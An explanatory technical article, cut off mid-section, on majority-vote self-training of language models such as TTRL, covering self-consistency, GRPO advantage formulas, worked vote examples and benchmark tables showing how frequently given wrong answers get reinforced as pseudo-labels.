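# Frequency bias in majority-vote self-training: how common wrong answers are reinforced

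## How a model is trained on its own majority vote

Majority-vote self-training trains a language model on questions that have no answer key. The model answers each question many times, the training program treats the most common final answer as correct, and an update makes the responses that ended in that answer more likely. When the most common answer is wrong, the update reinforces the error and makes the correct answer less likely. Frequency bias is this tendency to favour an answer because it is common, whether or not it is right. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small open model trained this way ended up answering "1" to almost every question.

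### Voting without training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can either choose the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random draws can give different responses to the same question, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. A complete response, ending in a final answer, is called a rollout.

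In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of that variation. They sampled 40 step-by-step responses to each question from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The procedure, which they named self-consistency, needs no answer key and does not change the model.

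Their explanation was a hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to arrive at the same answer, while faulty ones tend to scatter. If so, the vote can be correct even on a question that the model usually gets wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% splits evenly over fourteen wrong answers, each gets 5%, and the correct answer leads each of them by six to one. But if 40 of those 70 points fall on a single plausible mistake, that mistake wins, and drawing more samples only makes its win more certain.

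Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so the useful information was in how many responses agreed. The researchers also noted that counting votes requires final answers that a program can compare. That is one reason most of the later experiments use mathematics problems with short answers.

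### From voting to training

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained the same PaLM model on its own majority votes. They sampled 32 reasoning paths for each training question, kept only those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The majority answer serves as a pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct during training although nobody has checked it.

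They acknowledged that the voted answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but relied on their finding on GSM8K that answers reached by a larger fraction of paths were more often right. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore tended to have few supporting paths and added few examples to the training data.

Training raised the accuracy of a single response on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, just short of the 74.4% the model had reached by voting before training. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a single response after training scored 93.0%, above the 90.0% from voting before training. Huang and colleagues also found that the best temperature for voting after training was 1.2, compared with the 0.7 recommended before. They suspected that training had narrowed the range of the model's outputs, so it needed more randomness to give varied responses.

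All of these pseudo-labels came from the original model, in one round. Reinforcement learning turns the procedure into a loop, in which the vote happens again and again as the model changes. Two groups published this step at about the same time: Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, whose title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

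### TTRL step by step

"Test-time" means that TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, one training step runs as follows.

1. Sample 64 rollouts from the current model. Zuo and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math models and for models already trained to reason at length, and 0.6 for the others.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout.
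3. Count the answers. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label, and the fraction of rollouts that give it is the vote share, $f$.
4. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Keep 32 of the 64 rollouts for the update, which saves computation.
6. Update the model so that rollouts with reward 1 become more probable and rollouts with reward 0 less so.

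The next time the question comes up, the updated model generates 64 new rollouts and a new vote is taken among them. The rollouts sampled for one question in one training step are called a group.

The 64-and-32 arrangement is still used, for example in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026). Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward with 32 rollouts per question for both the vote and the update. They trained mostly on separate question sets and tested the model on benchmarks it had not seen. They left rollouts with no readable answer out of the vote.

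### The policy gradient and GRPO

Step 6 hides most of the machinery. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to question $x$. The aim is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to do so:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}\big[r(y')\big]$$

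The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points towards parameters that make the response $y$ more probable. It is multiplied by the advantage, $A(y)$. A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which here is the average reward of the model's responses to the question. Subtracting the baseline does not change the gradient on average, but it makes an estimate from a few dozen samples much less noisy.

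The formula does not depend on where the reward came from, so a pseudo-label produces the same update as an identical entry in an answer key would.

TTRL estimates the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training with a reward model. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards:

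$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and the calculation is called group normalisation. An advantage therefore measures how a rollout's reward compares with those of the others in its group, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also stresses. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update makes the reasoning more or less likely along with the final answer. GRPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion since sampling, pushing it further in the same direction brings no additional gain.

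Many versions of such training add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when the two are identical. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write the full objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

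where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, usually from before the training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Shafayat and colleagues a much weaker 0.001. The penalty resists movement away from the reference in any direction. It slows the reinforcement of a wrong answer and of a right one alike.

The majority vote can be used with training algorithms other than GRPO. Zuo and colleagues tried PPO and PRIME in its place on one benchmark and got closely matching curves. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, another policy-gradient method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaced rewards with pairs of responses, training the model to prefer the one that agrees with the vote.

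### A group of eight

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one question, and training uses all eight for both the vote and the update. Four rollouts end in answer A, three in B and one in C.

A is the most common answer, so it becomes the pseudo-label, with a vote share of 4/8. The four A rollouts get reward 1 and the other four get 0. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each A rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each of the others has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

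The calculation never used the correct answer. If A is correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If B is correct, they are still +1 and −1. An answer key would have separated the two cases:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | From a key, if A is correct | From a key, if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −1 | +1.29 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.77 |

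In the last column only the three B rollouts earn a reward, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. If B is correct, training on the vote lowers the probability of these three correct rollouts and raises that of four wrong ones. The C rollout loses probability in every column, as it should. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a rollout gets the correct reward despite a wrong label, and such cases are a large part of the argument for why the method tolerates wrong labels.

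The same eight rollouts also illustrate the three scores that papers in this field report. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is correct, which researchers estimate by averaging over several responses. Some papers call the average over sixteen responses avg@16. Pass@k measures whether at least one of $k$ responses is correct, and maj@n measures whether the majority answer among $n$ responses is correct. If B is the right answer, this group has a pass@1 of 3/8, or 37.5%. Its pass@8 is 100% because B appears at least once, and its maj@8 is zero because B is not the majority answer.

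Training can also raise maj@k without raising pass@k. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did this on two mathematics benchmarks, using rewards from a model trained on judgements of correctness. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without enabling it to produce new ones.

### Why the method attracted interest

TTRL drew attention for its result on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the competition's questions alone, and its pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about eight more solved on an average attempt. Scores also rose on larger benchmarks: AMC, which comes from easier competitions by the same organisers; MATH-500,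 which has 500 competition-style problems; and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
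| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

*Pass@1 in per cent before and after TTRL, from Zuo and colleagues.*

More surprisingly, training raised the model's accuracy above its initial maj@n, which should have been the limit if the model had only learned to reproduce its initial majority answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy of single responses after training exceeded the untrained model's maj@64 on every benchmark in the comparison. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version on AMC, the final avg@16 exceeded the initial maj@16 by more than 20 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which a better model produces better votes, which give better rewards. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the same test questions with their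 true answers.

Shafayat and colleagues found something similar on questions outside the training set. When the training questions came from MATH or from older AIME papers, training on the majority vote matched the best held-out accuracy from training on true answers, within statistical error. On a third, harder training set, the gains eventually reversed, a pattern that He and colleagues later found across several label-free rewards.

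Part of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's jump from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 is probably the model learning to finish and state an answer. Its responses averaged roughly 1,750 to 2,340 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and between about 610 and 990 afterward. On AIME 2024, training seems to have brought the model's sampled answers closer to its best guess without improving that guess. Its pass@1 doubled, but its score with greedy decoding was 20.0% both before and after TTRL (the "before" figure comes from another paper).

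TTRL did poorly on GPQA at first. The model with the headline AIME result fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the smaller version gained 1.2 points. Both had started near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Later results are better. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen3-4B from 26.3% to 43.0% on GPQA and Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B from 36.4% to 48.5%, so the method can work on multiple-choice science questions with at least some models. Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B also improved, from 16.7% to 25.3%, but it started well below chance, and its gain may reflect little more than giving answers in a form the extractor could read.

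Within mathematics, too, training helped less on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five official levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and by 16.8 on the hardest, where the trained model still got fewer than four questions in ten right. They attributed the smaller gain to the model lacking the prior knowledge to learn from the harder questions.

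## When the most common answer is wrong

A majority vote can produce a wrong label for two reasons. Sometimes the model's most probable answer is wrong, and the vote selects it. In other cases the most probable answer is right, but a wrong one happens to appear more often among the few dozen rollouts in the group. Sampling more rollouts can correct only the second kind of error.

A model's modal answer is the answer it is most likely to give, which unlimited sampling would reveal. A wrong majority occurs when the modal answer is incorrect. A sampling error of the vote occurs when the winner of a finite vote is not the modal answer.

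*TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting the rewards in TTRL, defines the majority as the largest cluster of answers, which need not contain more than half of them. On hard questions it often doesn't. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examined 9,218 problems on which the most common answer from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, appeared in at most six of eight attempts. On 28% of these problems, that answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts.

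### Separating bias from luck

Wang and colleagues, the 2026 group that trained on pairs of responses, worked out how the two kinds of error combine. They took the simplest case, a question with only two possible answers and an odd number of votes. Let $B$ (for bias) be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ (for variation) be the probability that the winner of the vote is not the modal answer. Then

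$$\Pr(\text{wrong label})=B+(1-2B)\,V$$

If the modal answer is right, $B=0$ and the expression reduces to $V$, so the label is wrong exactly when the vote misses the mode. If the modal answer is wrong, $B=1$ and the expression becomes $1-V$, so the label can be correct only when sampling error makes the vote miss the mode.

The equality holds because, with only two possible answers, a vote that doesn't select one must select the other. With three or more, a vote that doesn't select a wrong modal answer may still select a different wrong answer, so the expression is a lower bound on the chance of a wrong label.

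$V$ shrinks quickly as the number of votes, $m$, grows. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single rollout is correct. The vote misses the mode only if the fraction of correct rollouts in the sample and the true probability $\rho$ lie on opposite sides of one half. The sample must therefore be off by at least the distance from $\rho$ to one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

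$$V\le \exp\!\left(-2m\left|\rho-\tfrac12\right|^2\right)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its most common answer is wrong. The bound on $V$ is 71% with 17 votes, 27% with 65 and 0.6% with 257. The bound is loose, since the true value with 65 votes is about 5%. A small $V$ here means that voting is likely to pick the wrong answer. A single rollout is wrong 60% of the time, while the winner of 257 votes is wrong at least 99.4% of the time.

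When the model is nearly undecided, the exponent is tiny. At 49% correct, it would take about 15,000 votes to bring the bound down to 5%. Sampling error therefore varies widely between questions. Wang and colleagues drew 32 rollouts for each of 83 AMC problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and the most common answer's share ranged from a small fraction of the rollouts to nearly all of them. When they trained that model with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question, the labels were steadier and accuracy rose more steadily with more rollouts. Their training method, which makes more cautious updates where the vote is split, is aimed only at this sampling error.

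As the number of votes grows, the rate of wrong labels across a set of questions approaches the fraction of questions whose modal answer is wrong, which Wang and colleagues call $\alpha$. If $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every question, this rate and $\alpha$ differ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. In their bound on the trained model's error, adding training pairs shrinks one term but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged.

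Similar results hold with many possible answers. *ETS* (2026) proves that the chance that the majority vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples, provided the correct answer is the most probable one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

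### A model that prefers a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.45 and the correct answer, B, with probability 0.30. The remaining 0.25 is spread over 25 other wrong answers at 0.01 each. A typical group of eight rollouts from this model might contain four As, three Bs and one C, where C is one of the other wrong answers.

Each new rollout raises A's lead over B by one with probability 0.45, lowers it by one with probability 0.30, and otherwise leaves it alone. After $n$ rollouts the expected lead is $0.15n$, with a standard deviation of about $0.85\sqrt{n}$. The lead grows in proportion to $n$ and the random variation only in proportion to its square root, so A pulls away. The normal approximation, which treats the lead as following a bell curve, gives these probabilities:

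| Votes | Expected lead of A over B | Standard deviation | Chance that A outvotes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 32 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 84% |
| 64 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 256 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 99.8% |

*Ties count half for each answer.*

The 25 rare answers almost never win, so the label is correct about 24% of the time with 16 votes and 8% of the time with 64. A label taken from one random rollout would be correct 30% of the time, so on this question voting makes the label less accurate, and adding more votes makes it worse.

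The samples almost always include the correct answer, with at least one B rollout in 99.7% of groups of 16. On real benchmarks, *TRUER* draws 32 responses per question and subtracts maj@32 from pass@32. The difference is the share of questions where at least one response was correct but the majority vote was wrong.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which seven rollouts give a wrong answer and four give the right one. The four correct rollouts get zero reward, the same as a wrong answer that appeared only once. Du and colleagues prove that this kind of reward can never carry more information about correctness than the answers themselves, and usually carries less. The upper limit applies to any reward computed from the answers. The practical loss is that the reward doesn't distinguish a strong runner-up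 from a stray error.

### A model with no preference

Luck matters most when the model gives no answer a higher probability than the others. Suppose it gives each of 100 answers with probability 1%. Among 16 rollouts, at least two will agree about 72% of the time, just as 23 people have even odds of sharing a birthday. Majority voting then makes a repeated answer the label, and even if the correct answer is among the hundred, that label will be right only 1% of the time.

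The update then makes the repeated answer more probable, though it was no more likely than the other answers before sampling. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), a study of how majority-vote training settles on an answer, notes that because the reward comes from the samples, the outcome is random even when each update is small.

Answers are more likely to match by chance in a larger group. AIME answers run from 0 to 999. A model guessing evenly among all thousand would give the same answer more than once in 11% of groups of 16, and in 87% of groups of 64, the number of votes TTRL uses. Real models guess unevenly, which makes repeats even more common.

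On problems with long solutions the opposite can happen, and the answers may scatter so widely that no two agree. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* treats such a problem as $k$ steps, each of which affects the final answer, so that two attempts match only if they match at every step. If the chance of matching on a step is at most $\bar p$, the chance that any two of $K$ attempts give the same final answer is at most

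$$\binom{K}{2}\,\bar p^{\,k}$$

With 16 attempts and $\bar p=0.6$, this comes to 73% for ten steps and 0.4% for twenty.

When no two rollouts agree, every answer ties with one vote, and the label depends on how the program handles ties. A voting baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives the whole group no reward if the top count is a tie. *SeRL* (2025), which trains a model on questions the model generates, picks the shortest of the tied answers. In a group with no agreement, any rule that always produces a winner rewards a rollout whose only vote is its own.

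### Each rollout votes for its own label

Self-agreement contributes to the reward in every group, because each rollout votes on the label that determines its reward. In the model with 100 equally likely answers, a new rollout that didn't vote would match the label 1% of the time. The 16 rollouts that voted match it about 11% of the time on average, if the program breaks ties at random. Nearly all of their average reward comes from their own votes, even though it looks like a sign of agreement.

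One could instead score each rollout against a vote among the others, which would bring the average reward in the no-preference model back to 1%. No published method appears to do this, although two do something similar.

Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, whose full name includes "leave-one-out" because each rollout is left out of its own baseline. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) defines a rollout's advantage as its own reward minus the average reward of the others in the group. But when the rewards come from a majority vote, the rollout still votes on the label used to score it.

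*CoRE* (2026) scores each answer by how strongly the rollouts behind it support one another. In the simplest version, an answer with $n$ rollouts scores $n-1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the same for every answer (and is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' $\alpha$). Subtracting the same amount from every answer's count doesn't change their order, so this version chooses the same label as an ordinary vote.

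Leaving each rollout out of its own vote would matter only where one vote can change the result. In the example with A at 0.45 and B at 0.30, the two tie in about 9% of groups of 16 and 2% of groups of 64. In a tie, removing a rollout's own vote puts its answer one behind, so no rollout would earn a reward, which seems reasonable for an undecided vote. Whenever A leads by two or more, every A rollout would keep its reward, even if A is wrong.

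*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) leaves out the model's own votes and lets a panel of other models choose the label. On MATH-500 this raised a small model's score by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for training on its own majority and 5.5 for training on true answers. According to the paper, resampling one model repeats its systematic errors, which other models don't share. But in a further run, the panel gave a smaller gain than the model's own majority, 8.5 points compared with 9.0.

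This kind of systematic error can arise even when rollouts don't influence one another, because each may have, say, a 45% chance of giving the same wrong answer. Du and colleagues also prove that majority rewards are biased when a hidden factor shared by the whole group makes its rollouts correlated, but rollouts drawn independently from one model with one prompt have no obvious factor of that kind.

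### How often the majority is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the majority answer was wrong on three mathematics benchmarks and found that the share "rises sharply with difficulty". Their accuracy figures for 16-vote majorities, from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any training, indicate the scale:

| Benchmark | Single response correct | Majority of 16 correct | Majority of 16 wrong |
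|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 81% |

Majority voting is more accurate than a single response on all three benchmarks, by more than 30 points on MATH-500. Even so, about a third of the voted labels are wrong on the easiest benchmark and about four fifths on the hardest. At the start of TTRL on AIME 2024, the model would be learning from correct labels on about six of the 30 problems.

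These percentages include both questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong and questions where the right answer is most likely but lost the vote by chance. A single round of 16 votes can't separate the two, but repeating the vote with many more rollouts would. Wrong labels that the larger vote corrected were probably sampling errors, while those that remained were probably the model's most likely answers. Some failures may also come from responses that hit the 2,560-token limit before reaching an answer.

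The rates are for one small model on particular questions. A stronger model would have fewer wrong majorities on the same problems, and would have as many only on harder ones.

### What an answer's frequency reveals

If wrong answers that won the vote usually had few votes, a program could at least give less weight to answers that won with few votes. Yu and colleagues tested how far this holds. They sampled 64 answers to each question, sorted them by how often they appeared, and used the answer keys to find what fraction was correct at each frequency. Common answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and in between the fraction correct varied sharply from one frequency to the next.

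The pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 and again on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. On the AIME problems, answers that appeared in five or fewer of the 64 rollouts (8%) could fairly safely be taken as wrong, and those that appeared in 45 or more (70%) as right. In the example with A at 0.45 and B at 0.30, the expected counts are 29 and 19, so the wrong answer A and the correct answer B both fall between these limits. Yu and colleagues use the finding to choose which rollouts to train on, preferring those with very rare or very common answers.

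They explain the shape of the curve with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be an answer's frequency, $C$ the event that the answer is correct, and $\bar C$ the event that it is not. Then

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid x)}{P(\bar C\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)}+\log\frac{p(x\mid C)}{p(x\mid \bar C)}$$

The left side is the log-odds that an answer with frequency $x$ is correct. The first term on the right depends only on how common correct answers are in the whole collection. The second compares how often correct and incorrect answers have that frequency. Correct answers far outnumber incorrect ones at high frequencies, and the reverse holds at low frequencies. In the middle, the two distributions overlap and their ratio is close to one, so the second term is close to zero and the frequency tells us almost nothing more about whether the answer is correct.

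The formula also explains why a threshold that is safe on one benchmark may not be safe on another. Suppose a given frequency is four times as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones. An answer with that frequency has an 80% chance of being correct if half of all answers are correct, but only a 31% chance if a tenth are.

A frequency measured from 64 rollouts is uncertain. An answer with a true probability of 0.45 will typically appear 21 to 37 times. The curves also include answers that lost their vote. An answer with 45 of 64 votes must have won, but one with 20 may have lost, so the curves don't show what fraction of pseudo-labels with 20 votes are correct.

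### Why votes cannot expose a confident error

Suppose 60 of 64 rollouts agree on each of two questions, but the shared answer is right for one question and wrong for the other. If the remaining four votes split the same way, any quantity computed from the votes, such as the winner's share or its lead over the runner-up, is the same for both questions. No rule that uses only these quantities can accept one label and reject the other. Drawing another thousand rollouts gives a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

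Wang and colleagues therefore call a wrong majority "generally unidentifiable" without supervision from outside the model. They use the vote share only as an indication of whether a second vote would have the same winner. After a 60-to-4 vote, the same answer would almost certainly win again on both questions.

The curves of Yu and colleagues don't solve this problem, because drawing them required answer keys and they describe averages. If 95% of answers above some frequency are correct, the curve justifies trusting those answers as a group but doesn't identify the 5% that are wrong. A vote-based filter offers the least protection against these errors because it uses a high vote share as evidence that an answer is correct.

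A curve measured before training may also stop applying once training begins, because the update raises the winning answer's vote share whether that answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. The average vote share rose to nearly one while pseudo-label accuracy stayed close to zero throughout, so by the end nearly unanimous votes were almost always for wrong answers. Benchmark accuracy ended at zero.

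Telling such cases apart requires outside evidence, such as the program that Liao and colleagues run to recompute an answer. How much damage the undetected errors do is a separate issue. Because an update combines many questions, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies whole batches to see whether the errors in the rewards share a component.

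## How the vote share sets the size of each update

How strongly a wrong label reinforces a wrong answer depends on the advantages. The reward depends only on whether a rollout matches the label, so the advantages in a group depend only on the vote share, $f$. In TTRL, the relevant share is the one among the 32 rollouts kept for the update.

### Three ways to compute the advantage

The mean reward is $f$. A matching rollout's reward is $1-f$ above the mean and any other rollout's is $f$ below it, so the variance is

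$$f(1-f)^2+(1-f)f^2=f(1-f)$$

Group normalisation divides by the square root of this, which gives

$$A_{\text{match}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},\qquad A_{\text{other}}=-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same two expressions for rewards based on an answer key, with the fraction of correct rollouts in place of $f$. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is $1-f$ for a match and $-f$ for any other rollout. A third option is to give +1 to every match and −1 to every other rollout, regardless of $f$.

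| Vote share | Group normalisation | Mean subtracted only | Fixed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2 and −0.5 | +0.8 and −0.2 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.5 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 and −3 | +0.1 and −0.9 | +1 and −1 |

*In each cell, the first number is for rollouts that match the label and the second for the rest.*

Normalised advantages are large in magnitude for rollouts in a small minority, whether or not they match the voted answer. In a group of 32, a single matching rollout gets an advantage of about +5.6, and a single non-matching rollout gets about −5.6.

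### The objection to normalisation

Two 2026 papers argue that these numbers make wrong labels more harmful. When an answer key supplies the label, a small $f$ means that the model rarely solves the problem, and a large push on a rare success is useful because the answer is known to be correct. With a majority vote, a small $f$ means that the rollouts barely agreed, so the label is more likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives its largest advantages to the rollouts with the least reliable labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for $A_{\text{match}}$ and reaches the same conclusion. Yan, Liang and colleagues warn that a few rollouts with a wrong answer can dominate the update and make the model settle on that answer too early.

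A single rollout that matches the majority answer gets a larger advantage when the vote share is lower. The advantage is +2 at a vote share of 0.2 and +0.33 at 0.9, a ratio of six. Subtracting the mean reward is enough to produce this effect, since it gives 0.8 and 0.1, a ratio of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation then reduces that ratio to six, but it increases the ratio between a vote share of 0.2 and an even split of 0.5 from 1.6 to 2.

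Under these formulas, correct rollouts are penalized most when a large majority agrees on a wrong answer. If 90% of the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, each correct rollout is in the minority and gets −3. If the wrong answer wins with only 20%, each correct rollout gets −0.5.

### What the whole group contributes

A weak vote gives each matching rollout a large advantage, but it also has few matching rollouts. The total positive push, as an average over the group, is the fraction of matching rollouts times their advantage:

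$$f\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

The total negative push is the same size as the total positive push. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also finds this for GRPO with binary rewards. Each total is 0.5 at an even split, but 0.4 at a vote share of 0.2 and 0.3 at 0.9.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for a single group. Let $\bar s_{\text{match}}$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the matching rollouts, and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ the average over the rest. Before any clipping or KL penalty, the group's update is

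$$g=\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,\big(\bar s_{\text{match}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the direction, from the other responses towards those that match the label. The square root sets the strength. If the program only subtracts the mean, the direction is the same and the factor in front becomes $f(1-f)$. Normalisation therefore multiplies a group's update by $1/\sqrt{f(1-f)}$:

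| Vote share | Strength, mean subtracted only | Strength, normalised | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

The multiplier is the same at $f$ and $1-f$, so normalisation boosts a 90% vote as much as a 10% vote, and more than a 20% vote. Suppose a batch contains one question with a 90% vote and one with a 20% vote, and the contrast between matching and other responses is equally large in both. Normalisation then lowers the 20% vote's share of the combined update from 64% to 57%. If an even split replaces the 90% vote, normalisation raises that share from 39% to 44%. Whether normalisation favours weak votes overall therefore depends on the other votes in the batch.

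The per-rollout objection is still partly right, because when the vote is weak, the update's direction comes from few examples. At a vote share of 0.2, about six of 32 rollouts match the label, compared with 16 at a vote share of 0.5. An average over six is noisier, so the update reinforces more of whatever is peculiar to those six responses, even when the label is right.

### The case for dividing

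When training uses an answer key, the same multiplier gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Bay and Yearick show that, with large groups, normalised training maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the multiplier in the table. They calculated the effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the total push with normalisation and 13.9% without it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the difference was smaller, with 17.0% for normalised training and 14.3% for unnormalised training.

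These percentages don't carry over directly to majority voting, where the vote share replaces the solve rate. With an answer key, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time is near the bottom of the range. But if half the rollouts give the same wrong answer, the problem counts as evenly split under majority voting and gets the largest total push a group can have.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards, treating the division as a step size that adapts to each question. Questions with nearly uniform rewards produce small gradients, and the division lets training make more progress on them. That progress is towards correct answers when the rewards come from an answer key, but with a pseudo-label it is towards the label, even if the label is wrong.

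### Fixed advantages push in the same direction

Fixed advantages look like a more thorough change, since they remove both the mean and the standard deviation. But they can be rewritten as

$$A=2r-1=2\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

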